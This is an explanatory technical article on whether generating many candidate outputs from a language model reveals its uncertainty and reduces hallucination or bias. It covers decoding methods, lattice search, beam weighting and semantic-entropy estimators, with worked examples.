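# Whether generating many candidate outputs exposes a language model's uncertainty and reduces hallucination or bias

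## How a language model gives one output or many

A large language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A chat assistant built on such a model usually shows one answer to a question, but the model's probabilities cover an enormous number of others, and software can return several of them. Each complete output that a model could give to a prompt is a candidate, and the several outputs produced for one prompt form a candidate set. In *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices*, Xu, Jonnalagadda and Durrett (2021) present a method that packs thousands of candidate summaries or translations into one data structure. They argue that a second model, checking the outputs for errors or toxic text, could more easily find an acceptable one in a large set, without retraining the model that wrote them. The contents of a candidate set depend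 heavily on the procedure that produced it.

### Probabilities for whole texts

Language models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Multiplying the token probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole output. For a prompt x and an output y of T tokens:

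p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The model assigns a probability to every sequence it could write, including false and ungrammatical ones. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that a high probability means a text is typical, not that it is correct. Long texts also have tiny probabilities, even when they are ordinary. For example, if each of fifty tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.005.

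Suppose that after the words "The company, founded in", a model assigns probabilities of 0.40 to 1989, 0.35 to 1999 and 0.25 to 1994, and that each year is a single token. A real model would leave a little probability for other years and phrasings.

### From probabilities to text

A decoding rule turns the distribution into text. Aboulalaâ separates two operations, reshaping the token probabilities (or leaving them alone) and then drawing one token. The draw works like a dart thrown at random at a line of length one, on which each token covers a stretch as long as its probability. In the example, 1989 covers 0 to 0.40, 1999 covers 0.40 to 0.75, and 1994 covers the rest, so a dart that lands at 0.62 selects 1999. The software adds that token to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until a token that marks the end is drawn.

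Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. The same prompt therefore gives the same output each time (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025), so a request for ten outputs returns ten identical copies. Greedy decoding also doesn't reliably find the most probable whole text. Suppose the next token is 1989 with probability 0.40 and 1999 with probability 0.35. Ten words are equally likely to follow 1989, each with probability 0.10, while one word follows 1999 with probability 0.80. Greedy decoding chooses 1989, although the best two-token continuation from there has probability 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, compared with 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28 for the best one starting with 1999.

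Sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Running the whole process several times independently produces several outputs, and duplicates are kept. Users can adjust the probabilities with a temperature T, which divides the scores before the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the three years have probabilities of 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18, and at 2 they have 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

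Sampling from the full distribution is risky in long texts because thousands of implausible tokens have minute probabilities that may add up to, say, 3% at each step. At that rate, a 500-token output will almost certainly include at least one of them, and the rest of the text builds on the mistake. To address this, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws a token. The set may hold one token where the model is confident and around a thousand where it is not. Multiple outputs are still independent runs, but none of them can contain a discarded token at that position. With p at 0.9, all three years remain possible. Lowering p to 0.7 keeps only 1989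 and 1999, so 1994 never appears, however many outputs the user requests. Aboulalaâ describes nucleus sampling, typically combined with temperature, as the default in deployed chat systems.

Beam search involves no chance. It keeps a fixed number B of partial texts. At each step it extends each text by every token in the vocabulary, ranks the results by total probability and keeps the best B. When it finishes, it can return all B texts, no two identical, with a probability for each. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, use those probabilities as weights, dividing each by the sum for all B texts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, write that the method suits translation and summarization, where output length is fairly predictable. Conversational systems had largely abandoned it by 2026.

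Beam outputs often differ only in punctuation or small changes of word form, as *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (2019) notes. To make them more varied, Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, split the beam into groups and added a term to the score that rewards a group for differing from the groups before it. In one version, a token's score drops by a penalty for each earlier group that chose it at the same step. For example, with three groups of one text each, scores equal to the natural logarithm of the probability, and a penalty of 0.5, the first group picks 1989. For the second group, the score of 1989 drops from −0.92 to −1.42, so the group picks 1999, at −1.05. For the third, 1999 has dropped to −1.55, so the group picks 1994, which at −1.39 is narrowly ahead of 1989. With a penalty of 0.4, the third group would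 have picked 1989 again. A very large penalty can outweigh the model's probabilities and produce ungrammatical text.

The rules give these results on the example:

| Decoding rule | Outputs requested | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10 | 1989, ten times |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 10 | Most likely tally: 1989 four times, 1999 four times, 1994 twice |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.7 | 10 | On average 1989 five times and 1999 five times; never 1994 |
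| Beam search, B = 3 | 3 | 1989, 1999 and 1994, once each, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 |
| Diverse beam search, three groups, penalty 0.5 | 3 | 1989, 1999 and 1994, once each |

The tally varies between sets of ten samples. Even the four-four-two split occurs in only about one set in thirteen, and roughly 8% of sets miss at least one of the three years.

A user can also get several answers without changing the decoding rule by asking for a list in the prompt. The model then writes the whole list as one output, and the probabilities for each item depend on the items before it.

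### Hallucination and social bias

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source it should follow. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any statement that the document being summarized does not support, even a true one. As models began answering questions without a source document, the word expanded to include factual errors.

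The two meanings can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model that, when asked where he lives, says he is a fictional character with no real address. That answer is a hallucination when judged against the passage, but it is correct about the world. In the company example, if the company opened in 1994, then "1989" is a factual hallucination, even though the model gave the right year a probability of 0.25. If the task is to summarize an article that mentions no founding year, all three candidates are hallucinations.

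Social bias is output that stereotypes a group, treats groups unequally or presents one group as the default. It differs from statistical bias, which is the systematic error of an estimate. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) traces disparities between groups to historical and structural differences in power. It divides the harms into representational harms, such as stereotypes and derogatory language, and allocational harms, meaning direct or indirect discrimination. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists quality of service as a further dimension.

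A slur is biased in a single output. Other biases exist only as a pattern: one story about a male surgeon is unremarkable, and a hundred stories in which every surgeon is a man are not. For patterns of this sort Gallegos and colleagues give a formal condition, group fairness. It requires that some chosen statistic M differ between any two groups G and G′ by no more than a small tolerance ε:

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

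If a model recommends interviews for 52% of the applicants in one group and 48% in another, it meets the condition when the tolerance is five percentage points but not when it is three. Someone has to choose both the statistic and the tolerance, and the authors call that choice subjective and dependent on context.

### Entropy, calibration and AUROC

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible outcomes. The entropy would be 0 if one year had probability 1, and it would reach 1.10, the maximum for three outcomes, if all three years were equally probable. The distribution in the example has an entropy of 1.08, whereas probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 0.11. Nobody can sum over every text a model might write, so researchers estimate the entropy from samples.

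Calibration is the match between stated or implied probability and the actual rate of being right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes it as the property that lets a reader treat a predictor's probabilities as accurate confidences. Suppose a model gives its top-ranked year a probability of 0.40 for each of a thousand companies. If the model is well calibrated, that year is right for about 400 companies and wrong for the other 600, so a well-calibrated model can still produce many false outputs. To check calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and plot the share of correct answers in each bin. They have to count answers with the same meaning as the same answer. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024), for instance, treats "5" and "five" this way.

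AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector picks out wrong answers. It is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. If a detector gives two wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.9 outscores all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.4 outscores two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, though it would alter the calibration of any probabilities read from those scores. Some papers multiply the figure by 100. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports 63.34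 where others would write 0.63.

### Why outputs differ from one another

Two samples may differ only in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that a model split between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain in any way that matters. In their example, the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Adding the probabilities of the two answers that mean Paris gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. This entropy over meanings is called semantic entropy.

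Wording can also change which answer greedy decoding returns. If the model in the company example splits its 0.40 probability for 1989 equally between "1989" and "the year 1989", each phrasing has 0.20, and greedy decoding returns 1999. The mode, meaning the most probable answer after adding together phrasings with the same meaning, is still 1989.

Samples may also differ because the model lacks a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Researchers call this uncertainty epistemic, and better training or consulting a reference source can reduce it.

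Finally, a question may have several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to name an animal that lives in the desert. A model with complete knowledge of desert animals could still spread its probability over dozens of them. Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. "Who won the championship in 2024?", an example from Nahum and colleagues, has a different answer for each sport and league. Variation that comes from the task rather than from gaps in knowledge is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks treat as irreducible. Goloburda and colleagues object that the label fits language poorly, since a clarifying question can remove an ambiguity. They distinguish missing knowledge, ambiguity and multiple right answers because each calls for a different response. A system that lacks a fact should abstain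 or look it up, one that faces an ambiguous question should ask what the user meant, and one that has several right answers can give any of them.

The probabilities in the company example, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, could arise in more than one of these cases. If earlier text has identified a real firm, only one founding year is right, and the spread over three years reflects missing knowledge. If the words open a short story about an invented firm, all three years are acceptable.

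## The claim that showing many options reveals uncertainty

Xu and colleagues make this claim in the risks appendix of their paper on lattices, which they posted in December 2021 and published the following July at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They concede that some of the extra outputs their method produces may be biased or false, but say that presenting many options better reflects the model's uncertainty and that this may help mitigate those risks. The paper's experiments examine how large and varied the candidate sets are and whether the candidates are relevant and grammatical, but don't test this claim.

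### How the lattice is built

Xu and colleagues wanted to generate as many outputs as possible above a probability threshold, instead of only the most probable one. Beam search suited this goal badly. On news summaries, it discarded 71.3% of the partial texts it explored and produced outputs that were near-copies of one another. The probability it maximizes also had almost no correlation (0.092) with quality, measured as similarity to a human-written summary. They replaced beam search with a method that has three parts.

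1. Best-first search. The algorithm keeps a queue of partial texts ranked by total log-probability. It takes the top one, runs the model once, and adds the five most probable continuations to the queue. Beam search moves all its texts forward together and drops the ones that fall behind, whereas here a partial text can wait in the queue until its turn comes.

2. Greedy completion. A text loses probability with every added token, so plain best-first search keeps jumping back to short fragments and may finish few outputs or none. To prevent this, the algorithm gives the most probable next token infinite priority. It therefore follows that token, then the most probable one after it, and so on to the end of the text, and only then returns to the best branch left in the queue.

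3. Merging. Before extending a fragment, the algorithm checks whether it ends in the same few tokens as an earlier fragment of similar length. For example, one fragment may describe a Cardiff firm as a recycling company and another as a waste management company, but both end in "company has gone into". The algorithm links the two and stops extending the duplicate, and any ending it finds for one then serves both.

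The result is a lattice, a network of words in which every route from the start to an end marker is one output. Merging greatly increases the number of routes. For example, a lattice with ten two-way choices in a row holds 1,024 outputs but stores only twenty words for those choices.

The merge has two versions. The cautious one joins two fragments only at the point where they match, and the aggressive one also fuses the matching words before that point, which gives a denser lattice. Both are approximations because a language model's predictions depend on all the preceding text, not only the last few words. Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 merges of each kind by letting the model continue both fragments greedily for four tokens. When merging required four matching tokens, the two continuations were identical in 71.2% of cautious merges and 62.5% of aggressive ones.

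### The test on news summaries

The main test used BART, a summarization model from 2020, on 100 English news articles from XSum, a dataset with human-written summaries. Each lattice search could run the model about 560 times per article.

The quality measure was ROUGE-2, which scores an output from 0 to 100 by how many pairs of adjacent words it shares with the human-written reference. If the reference is "the company opened in 1994", the output "the company opened in 1989" shares three of the reference's four word pairs and scores 75. "It began trading in 1994" shares only "in 1994" and scores 25, although it has the year right.

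Xu and colleagues report both the average score of 1,000 outputs drawn from the lattice and the best-output score, which is the score of the output in the set closest to the reference. They used a separate grammar-correction model to count the errors.

| Method | Outputs per article | Average ROUGE-2 | Best-output ROUGE-2 | Grammar errors per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 0.5% |
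| Beam search | 20 | 17.7 | 26.3 | 0.3% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 20 | 13.3 | 28.1 | 0.8% |
| Best-first search, no merging | 30 | 15.6 | 30.1 | 0.4% |
| Lattice, cautious merging | 7,758 | 15.2 | 35.8 | 0.8% |
| Lattice, aggressive merging | 95,744 | 13.2 | 36.8 | 1.4% |

A typical output from the largest lattice resembles the reference less than the greedy output does, while the best one resembles it far more. Finding the best output requires the reference, which no user has, so its score of 36.8 is the highest a selection method could reach. Most of the gain is already present at about 7,800 outputs, and increasing the number to about 96,000 raises the best score by one point but lowers the average by two. Grammatical errors also become more common. At a rate of 1.4% per token, a 25-token summary contains an error about one time in three, compared with one in eight for greedy decoding.

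None of these figures measures factual accuracy or bias. ROUGE-2 gives a high score to a false sentence worded like the reference, as the founding-year example shows, and it does not detect stereotypes. The results show that the lattice holds many varied outputs, some close to what a person wrote, but they do not test the claim in the appendix.

### Several founding years at once

The nearest thing to evidence on the claim is Xu and colleagues' manual error analysis of the lattices. One type of error came from bad merges, such as a summary that begins "GPs, nurses and nurses should". The other type appears in the earlier company example, where the model guesses what follows "The company, founded in" and the lattice stores guesses such as 1989 and 1999 side by side. Xu and colleagues call it incorrect to encode all of these. Their method assumes that high-scoring outputs are good, which fails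 when the model is inventing a fact. They add that the same error can occur with beam search, but is less likely because beam search prunes more.

This case supports the claim. The greedy summary states one founding year as flatly as everything else in the text, but a reader who sees two or three different years learns that the model was uncertain about the date and can check it.

The same case is also the best argument against the claim. At most one of the stored years can be true, so the lattice has turned one possible hallucination into several. Readers can see the uncertainty only if they compare routes, because each summary is worded as confidently as the greedy one. Pruning removes false years, but it also removes the evidence that the model was unsure.

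### The follow-up on best-k search

*Best-k Search Algorithm for Neural Text Generation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), which shares only one author, Jiacheng Xu, with the earlier paper, developed the search further and left out the merging. Best-k search extends the k best fragments at once, with k set to 5 or 10, so a graphics processor can handle them as a batch. With k at 10, a summary took 1.2 seconds, compared with 13.7 seconds for plain best-first search and 0.7 seconds for beam search.

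An age penalty replaces greedy completion. A fragment found at step s has its score at step t changed by

−κ(t − s)^β

where κ sets the weight of the penalty and β its shape. With both at 1, at step 5 a fragment found at step 1 loses four points and one found at step 4 loses one, so the search tends to finish what it has recently started. To save time and memory, the algorithm also drops any next token with a probability below 0.05.

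One of the examples shows that outputs can vary without the model being uncertain. The task was to write questions whose answer is Hillsboro, given a passage about that city in Oregon. Nucleus sampling mostly returned rewordings of one question, about the fifth-largest city in the state. Best-k search also produced questions about which town is home to Intel and which is known as the Silicon Forest. These questions differ in meaning but don't conflict, so their variety isn't a sign of doubt.

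Xu, Xiong and colleagues do not repeat the claim about uncertainty in the best-k paper, published at the ACL conference in July 2023. They value a varied set of outputs because a second model can choose from it, and they try this on machine translation. In the conference's checklist, they saw no substantial risk in the work and said the search algorithm would not be the cause of any toxic or biased outputs. The follow-up adds no support for the claim, but it is not a retraction either, since the two papers share few authors.

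### What the claim assumes

For many options to reveal uncertainty and thereby reduce harm, four things have to be true:

1. The candidate set represents the model's distribution.
2. The model is more often wrong where that distribution is widely spread.
3. A person or a program can make use of the spread.
4. All this holds for social bias as well as for false statements.

The lattice represents the model's distribution poorly. Only five continuations per step enter the queue, so if a model spreads its probability over thirty founding years, at most five can follow the same opening words. The lattice also lists options without showing their probabilities. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 could produce the same three years as probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, although the model is nearly certain only in the second case. The model runs about 560 times per article, so it cannot have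 scored more than a small fraction of 96,000 outputs from beginning to end. The rest are spliced together from separately scored parts, because after a merge the model scores new continuations using only one of the possible beginnings.

*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) gave early support for a link between uncertainty and error, reporting that candidates with higher average uncertainty were less fluent and more likely to contain hallucinations. Its remedy is a version of beam search that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each candidate's score. But low-uncertainty outputs may also leave out more information. In a task of describing tables of facts, 7.7% of them covered more of the table than the human reference did, compared with 16.9% of medium-uncertainty outputs.

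That result concerns uncertainty within a single candidate, averaged over its tokens, rather than disagreement between candidates. Token-level uncertainty can also come from having several ways to word something, as well as from doubt about facts. *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty* (Xu, Desai and Durrett, 2020), an earlier paper that shares two authors with the lattice paper, used "uncertainty" to mean the entropy of the next-token predictions, and found that low entropy went strongly with copying from the article. A summarizer's entropy can therefore rise when it stops copying and rephrases, even if nothing it writes is false.

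Even an accurate uncertainty signal can do harm if people misread it. In their ethics statement, Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy, hope that knowing a model's confidence could mitigate many harms of generated text. But they warn that systematic mistakes in assessing or communicating uncertainty could cause misplaced confidence, and they advise testing the system in the setting where people will use it.

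The claim is weakest for bias. When candidates give different founding years for the same organization, readers can see that at least one is wrong. A stereotype may not produce any such contradiction. A model may make every nurse in its stories a woman with hardly any uncertainty, and a set of candidates that accurately reflects the model's output distribution would then repeat the stereotype many times. The repetition might make the pattern easier to notice, even though the candidates don't disagree.

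### Showing, measuring and selecting

The claim also conflates three uses of a set of candidate outputs: showing them to the user, measuring how much they disagree, and selecting one to keep. Evidence that one use works is not evidence that the others do.

The appendix is about showing people the options, but nobody can read 96,000 summaries, so later researchers have looked for compact ways to present them. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should answer with one passage that describes its whole distribution of possible answers. Asked for the main city of France, it might say it is 75% sure of Paris but that Toulouse or Marseille is possible. To test such a passage, they hide a word in a fresh answer from the model and ask a second model to guess it, once after reading the passage and once after reading 50 sampled answers. The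 passage is judged more faithful when the two sets of guesses are closer. This score ranked a complete summary above one with some possibilities left out in 94.2% of cases, while a language model asked to judge directly did so in 47.9%. By this measure, even reasoning models had trouble describing their own distributions. Drawing samples first and then summarizing them worked, which supports generating many candidates.

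Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, instead train a model to list several answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared gap between each answer's confidence and its correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). In one example, the model lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. If only tuberculosis is correct, the average squared gap is (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.18, so the reward is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. The confidences may be somewhat unreliable, since the model ranked pneumonia above bronchitis in its reasoning for that example but gave both 0.30.

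On a medical diagnosis test, Puri and colleagues compared this model with one trained to give a single answer and sampled three times. This model scored higher for correct diagnoses per set (0.77 versus 0.65), but a single answer from it was less accurate (0.43 versus 0.55). A reader therefore has to consider the full list to benefit.

A system can measure disagreement among candidates without showing any of them to the user. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), a second model reads several responses to a question and analyses where they disagree. In one case, the responses differed because they relied on different interpretations of "in 1920", which suggests that the question was ambiguous rather than that the model lacked knowledge.

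The lattice paper's introduction proposed selecting one output from the candidates, which needs shortcuts at this scale. In *EEL* (2023), scoring every route through a lattice took an average of 17.95 seconds per candidate set, and a method that encodes the lattice compactly made close to the same choices with much less computation. Selection may well remove a false founding year, but the user then sees only one output and can't tell how many of the rejected candidates disagreed with it.

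## Whether a set of candidates represents the model's distribution

The claim assumes that a set of candidates represents the model's distribution. Whether it does depends on how the software produced the set and on whether the reader gets counts, probabilities or only the texts.

### Frequency and membership

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. In independent samples at temperature 1, each answer appears roughly in proportion to its probability, so about 900 of a thousand samples will be the first answer. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that an average over independent samples is unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average) and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. In the earlier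 company example, 1989 had a probability of 0.40, so its frequency among the samples has a standard error of 0.15 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred.

Ten samples therefore give only a rough picture of the distribution. For the answers with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the most likely result is ten copies of the first answer. This happens 35% of the time, and neither of the other two answers appears.

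A beam of three, by contrast, returns each answer exactly once, so a reader who sees only the texts could mistake them for an even three-way split, with an entropy of 1.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy calculated from their probabilities is 0.39 nats. An output in the beam is probable compared with others, but the reader needs the probabilities to know how probable. Diverse beam search deliberately distorts the distribution further, since its penalty for similarity can bring in an answer for being different.

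Sample frequencies match the model's probabilities only when sampling at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens. Other temperatures can be better for some purposes. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* reports that fixed temperatures give miscalibrated confidence in the meanings of answers, and proposes tuning a single temperature instead. Tuning may bring the frequencies closer to how often the answers are correct, but the frequencies then describe an adjusted distribution instead of the model's original one.

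### Weighting a beam by probability

Fadeeva and colleagues measured how often samples repeat one another. They had a four-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 generate ten answers to each of 2,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Copies of earlier samples made up 30–50% of the samples for answers of two to four tokens, and about 17% for answers of eight tokens or more.

Duplicate candidates are wasted computation if the software can read the probability of each output, because a second copy then adds no information. Someone who sees only the texts, however, can use the duplicates to estimate that probability. For example, nine identical answers out of ten suggest a probability of around 0.9.

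Their alternative is the probability-weighted beam described earlier. The quantity they estimate is dissimilarity, the average difference in meaning between the answer shown and everything else the model might have said. A second model scores the similarity s of two outputs from 0 to 1. Sampling estimates dissimilarity with a plain average of 1 − s, while the beam estimate is

Σ wᵢ(1 − sᵢ), with wᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ

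where pᵢ is the probability of beam output i. If the user sees the answer at 0.90 and the other two contradict it completely, the weighted estimate is 0.10. Without weights it would be 0.67.

The beam estimate ignores every output outside the beam, so Fadeeva and colleagues ask when it still beats sampling. Let m be the total probability of the beam, and let μ_in and μ_out be the average dissimilarity inside and outside it. The true value is m·μ_in + (1 − m)·μ_out. The beam gives μ_in, so its error is (1 − m)|μ_in − μ_out|. The typical error of M samples is σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of dissimilarity across the model's outputs. The beam is therefore more accurate whenever

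(1 − m)|μ_in − μ_out| < σ/√M

Nobody can compute μ_out, because it covers all the outputs that the search did not reach. To get a condition on m alone, Fadeeva and colleagues use two limits: the gap between the averages is at most 1, and σ is at most 1/2. They conclude that the beam wins whenever

m > 1 − 1/(2√M)

For ten candidates, the threshold is 0.842. In the test, 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions met it, rising to 30–40% for answers of up to three tokens.

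However, the last step of the proof is wrong, because guaranteeing the inequality requires a lower limit on σ, and 1/2 is an upper limit. Suppose ten beam outputs hold 0.85 of the probability and all agree with the answer shown, while all other outputs contradict it. The beam estimate is 0, but the true value is 0.15. Since σ is 0.36, ten samples have a typical error of 0.11, which is smaller than the beam's error of 0.15 even though 0.85 is above the threshold.

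The proof can be repaired. The difference between the means inside and outside adds to the variance, so σ² is at least m(1 − m)(μ_in − μ_out)². Substituting this bound into the inequality gives m > M/(M + 1), or m > 0.909 for ten candidates. Some of the 22.7% may fall below this threshold.

The repaired condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it allows for the largest possible gap between average dissimilarity inside and outside the beam. If the beam holds only half the probability, but average dissimilarity is 0.30 inside and 0.35 outside, the beam's error is 0.025. Ten samples would have a typical error of about 0.15 if every output either fully agreed or fully disagreed with the answer.

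Fadeeva and colleagues tested six models on six question-answering datasets, with ten candidates per question. They scored each method by how much the quality of the remaining answers improved when they rejected the most uncertain ones, where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is perfect. Replacing samples with a weighted beam raised the average score for dissimilarity in all six models, by between 0.001 and 0.046. The largest gain was for the instruction-tuned Gemma, from 0.206 to 0.252. Some scores on individual datasets fell. For example, the base Gemma went from 0.626 to 0.611 on HotpotQA, where questions come with supporting passages.

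These scores are weak evidence that the beam represents the distribution. They depend only on how a method ranks the answers, and an estimate that overstates the uncertainty of every answer can still rank them usefully. When Fadeeva and colleagues gave all ten beam outputs equal weight, the score for the base version of Llama 3.1 rose from 0.623 to 0.668 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.502 to 0.470 on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions.

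Probability weights generally worked less well with diverse beam search than with ordinary beam search. For Llama on TriviaQA, one measure, based on how far the answer lies from the average of the candidates, scored 0.581 with ordinary beams but below zero with diverse beams at every diversity penalty tested. This is probably because the weights can reduce the influence of improbable outputs that the penalty brings in, but can't restore the probable ones it pushes out.

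### Long outputs

The advantage of the weighted beam became negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more, and the experiments capped answers at 20 tokens. Fadeeva and colleagues leave longer text as an open question, but a beam probably can't cover most of the distribution there. For example, if the most probable fifty-token output has a probability of 0.5%, any ten outputs have a combined probability of at most 5%. Dividing each output's probability by that total then treats the 5% as the whole distribution.

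The distortion can be large even when the beam holds most of the probability. Suppose the two most probable outputs have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.30 lies elsewhere. Rescaling the two to 0.71 and 0.29 gives an entropy of 0.60. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, derive a lower limit for the true entropy H that doesn't need rescaling. If p_K is the smallest probability among the top K outputs, every output outside them has a probability of at most p_K, so

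H ≥ −ln p_K − Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/p_K)

In this example the limit is 1.15, nearly twice the rescaled figure. The proof requires the K outputs to be the most probable of all possible outputs. Nguyen and colleagues generated theirs with diverse beam search, which does not guarantee this.

Independent samples cover long texts without cutting anything off, but the texts almost never repeat. Ten long samples are usually ten different strings, so each has a frequency of 0.1 whatever its probability. If software can read the probabilities, the average of −ln p over the samples is an unbiased estimate of the entropy over strings, even if no string repeats. Re and colleagues make this estimate more precise by replacing the −ln p of the token drawn at each step with the entropy of the whole next-token distribution, which the model has already computed. Across entropy and several related measures, their method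 reduced the variance in every configuration they tested, and in the best case it matched the precision of 17 times as many ordinary samples.

Semantic entropy groups the outputs by meaning, which brings the repetition back, since a hundred different sentences may all give the same founding year. But a long text makes several statements, and two texts can agree on some and differ on others. *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, by Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, finds that semantic entropy already becomes less effective with longer one-sentence answers. The paper attributes this to the fact that semantic entropy ignores how much the answers vary within a group and how far apart the groups are.

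### Meanings that small samples miss

Although sample frequencies are unbiased, the entropy calculated from them is too low on average. A meaning missing from the sample adds nothing to the sum, and its share of the probability goes to the meanings that appear. If ten meanings are equally probable, the true entropy is 2.30. Ten samples contain six or seven of those meanings on average, and the entropy of seven meanings is at most 1.95.

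McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed that the usual estimate of semantic entropy, described in the next section, is too low at typical sample sizes. Using the probabilities of the sampled outputs didn't help much, because the standard method rescales those to sum to one as well.

Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see. Meanings that occur only once in the sample are the clue, since many of them suggest that more remain unseen. With n samples and f₁ meanings seen once, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

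C = 1 − f₁/n

The Chao–Shen formula then multiplies each observed frequency p̂ by C, to leave room for unseen meanings. It also divides each term by the chance that a meaning that common would have appeared in the sample at all:

H = −Σ C·p̂ ln(C·p̂) / [1 − (1 − C·p̂)ⁿ]

Suppose ten samples give one founding year five times, another twice and three others once each. The uncorrected entropy is 1.36. Three of the ten samples give a year that occurs only once, so C is 0.7. Multiplying by C lowers the probability of the most common year from 0.5 to 0.35, and the second adjustment barely changes its term. The probability of each year seen once falls from 0.1 to 0.07. A year with that probability would appear in only 52% of sets of ten samples, so the formula roughly doubles its term. The corrected entropy is 1.81.

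Good–Turing fails when all ten samples differ, because C is then 0. McCabe and colleagues add a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the answers in each pair imply each other. They use the larger of the two estimates, or only the second when all the samples differ. They then calculate coverage by dividing the number of meanings seen by the estimated total.

They tested this on five models of up to 12 billion parameters and four datasets, taking the entropy from 100 samples as the true value. Their version had the lowest error of the three they compared in all twenty combinations of model and dataset. On biomedical questions with Gemma 3, the mean squared error fell from 1.79 to 0.69. The 100-sample entropy is probably a little low for questions with many possible answers, so the real shortfall may be larger.

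The correction can also overshoot. For three questions, Gemma 3 gave only two meanings in 100 samples, but the rare one happened to appear among the first ten. The corrected entropy was then about ten times too high. Grouping errors can also make the entropy too high, by splitting one meaning into two.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses both frequencies and probabilities. The probability of a meaning is at least the sum of the probabilities of its distinct wordings seen so far. In the earlier example about the capital of France, "Paris" had a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4. One sample of each shows that the meaning Paris has a probability of at least 0.9, and that all other answers together have at most 0.1. Without the probabilities, two samples would establish very little. The method combines these lower limits with the counts in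 a Bayesian estimate, and draws more samples for a question while the estimate remains too uncertain. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the standard method to detect hallucinations equally well.

### Steering towards different meanings

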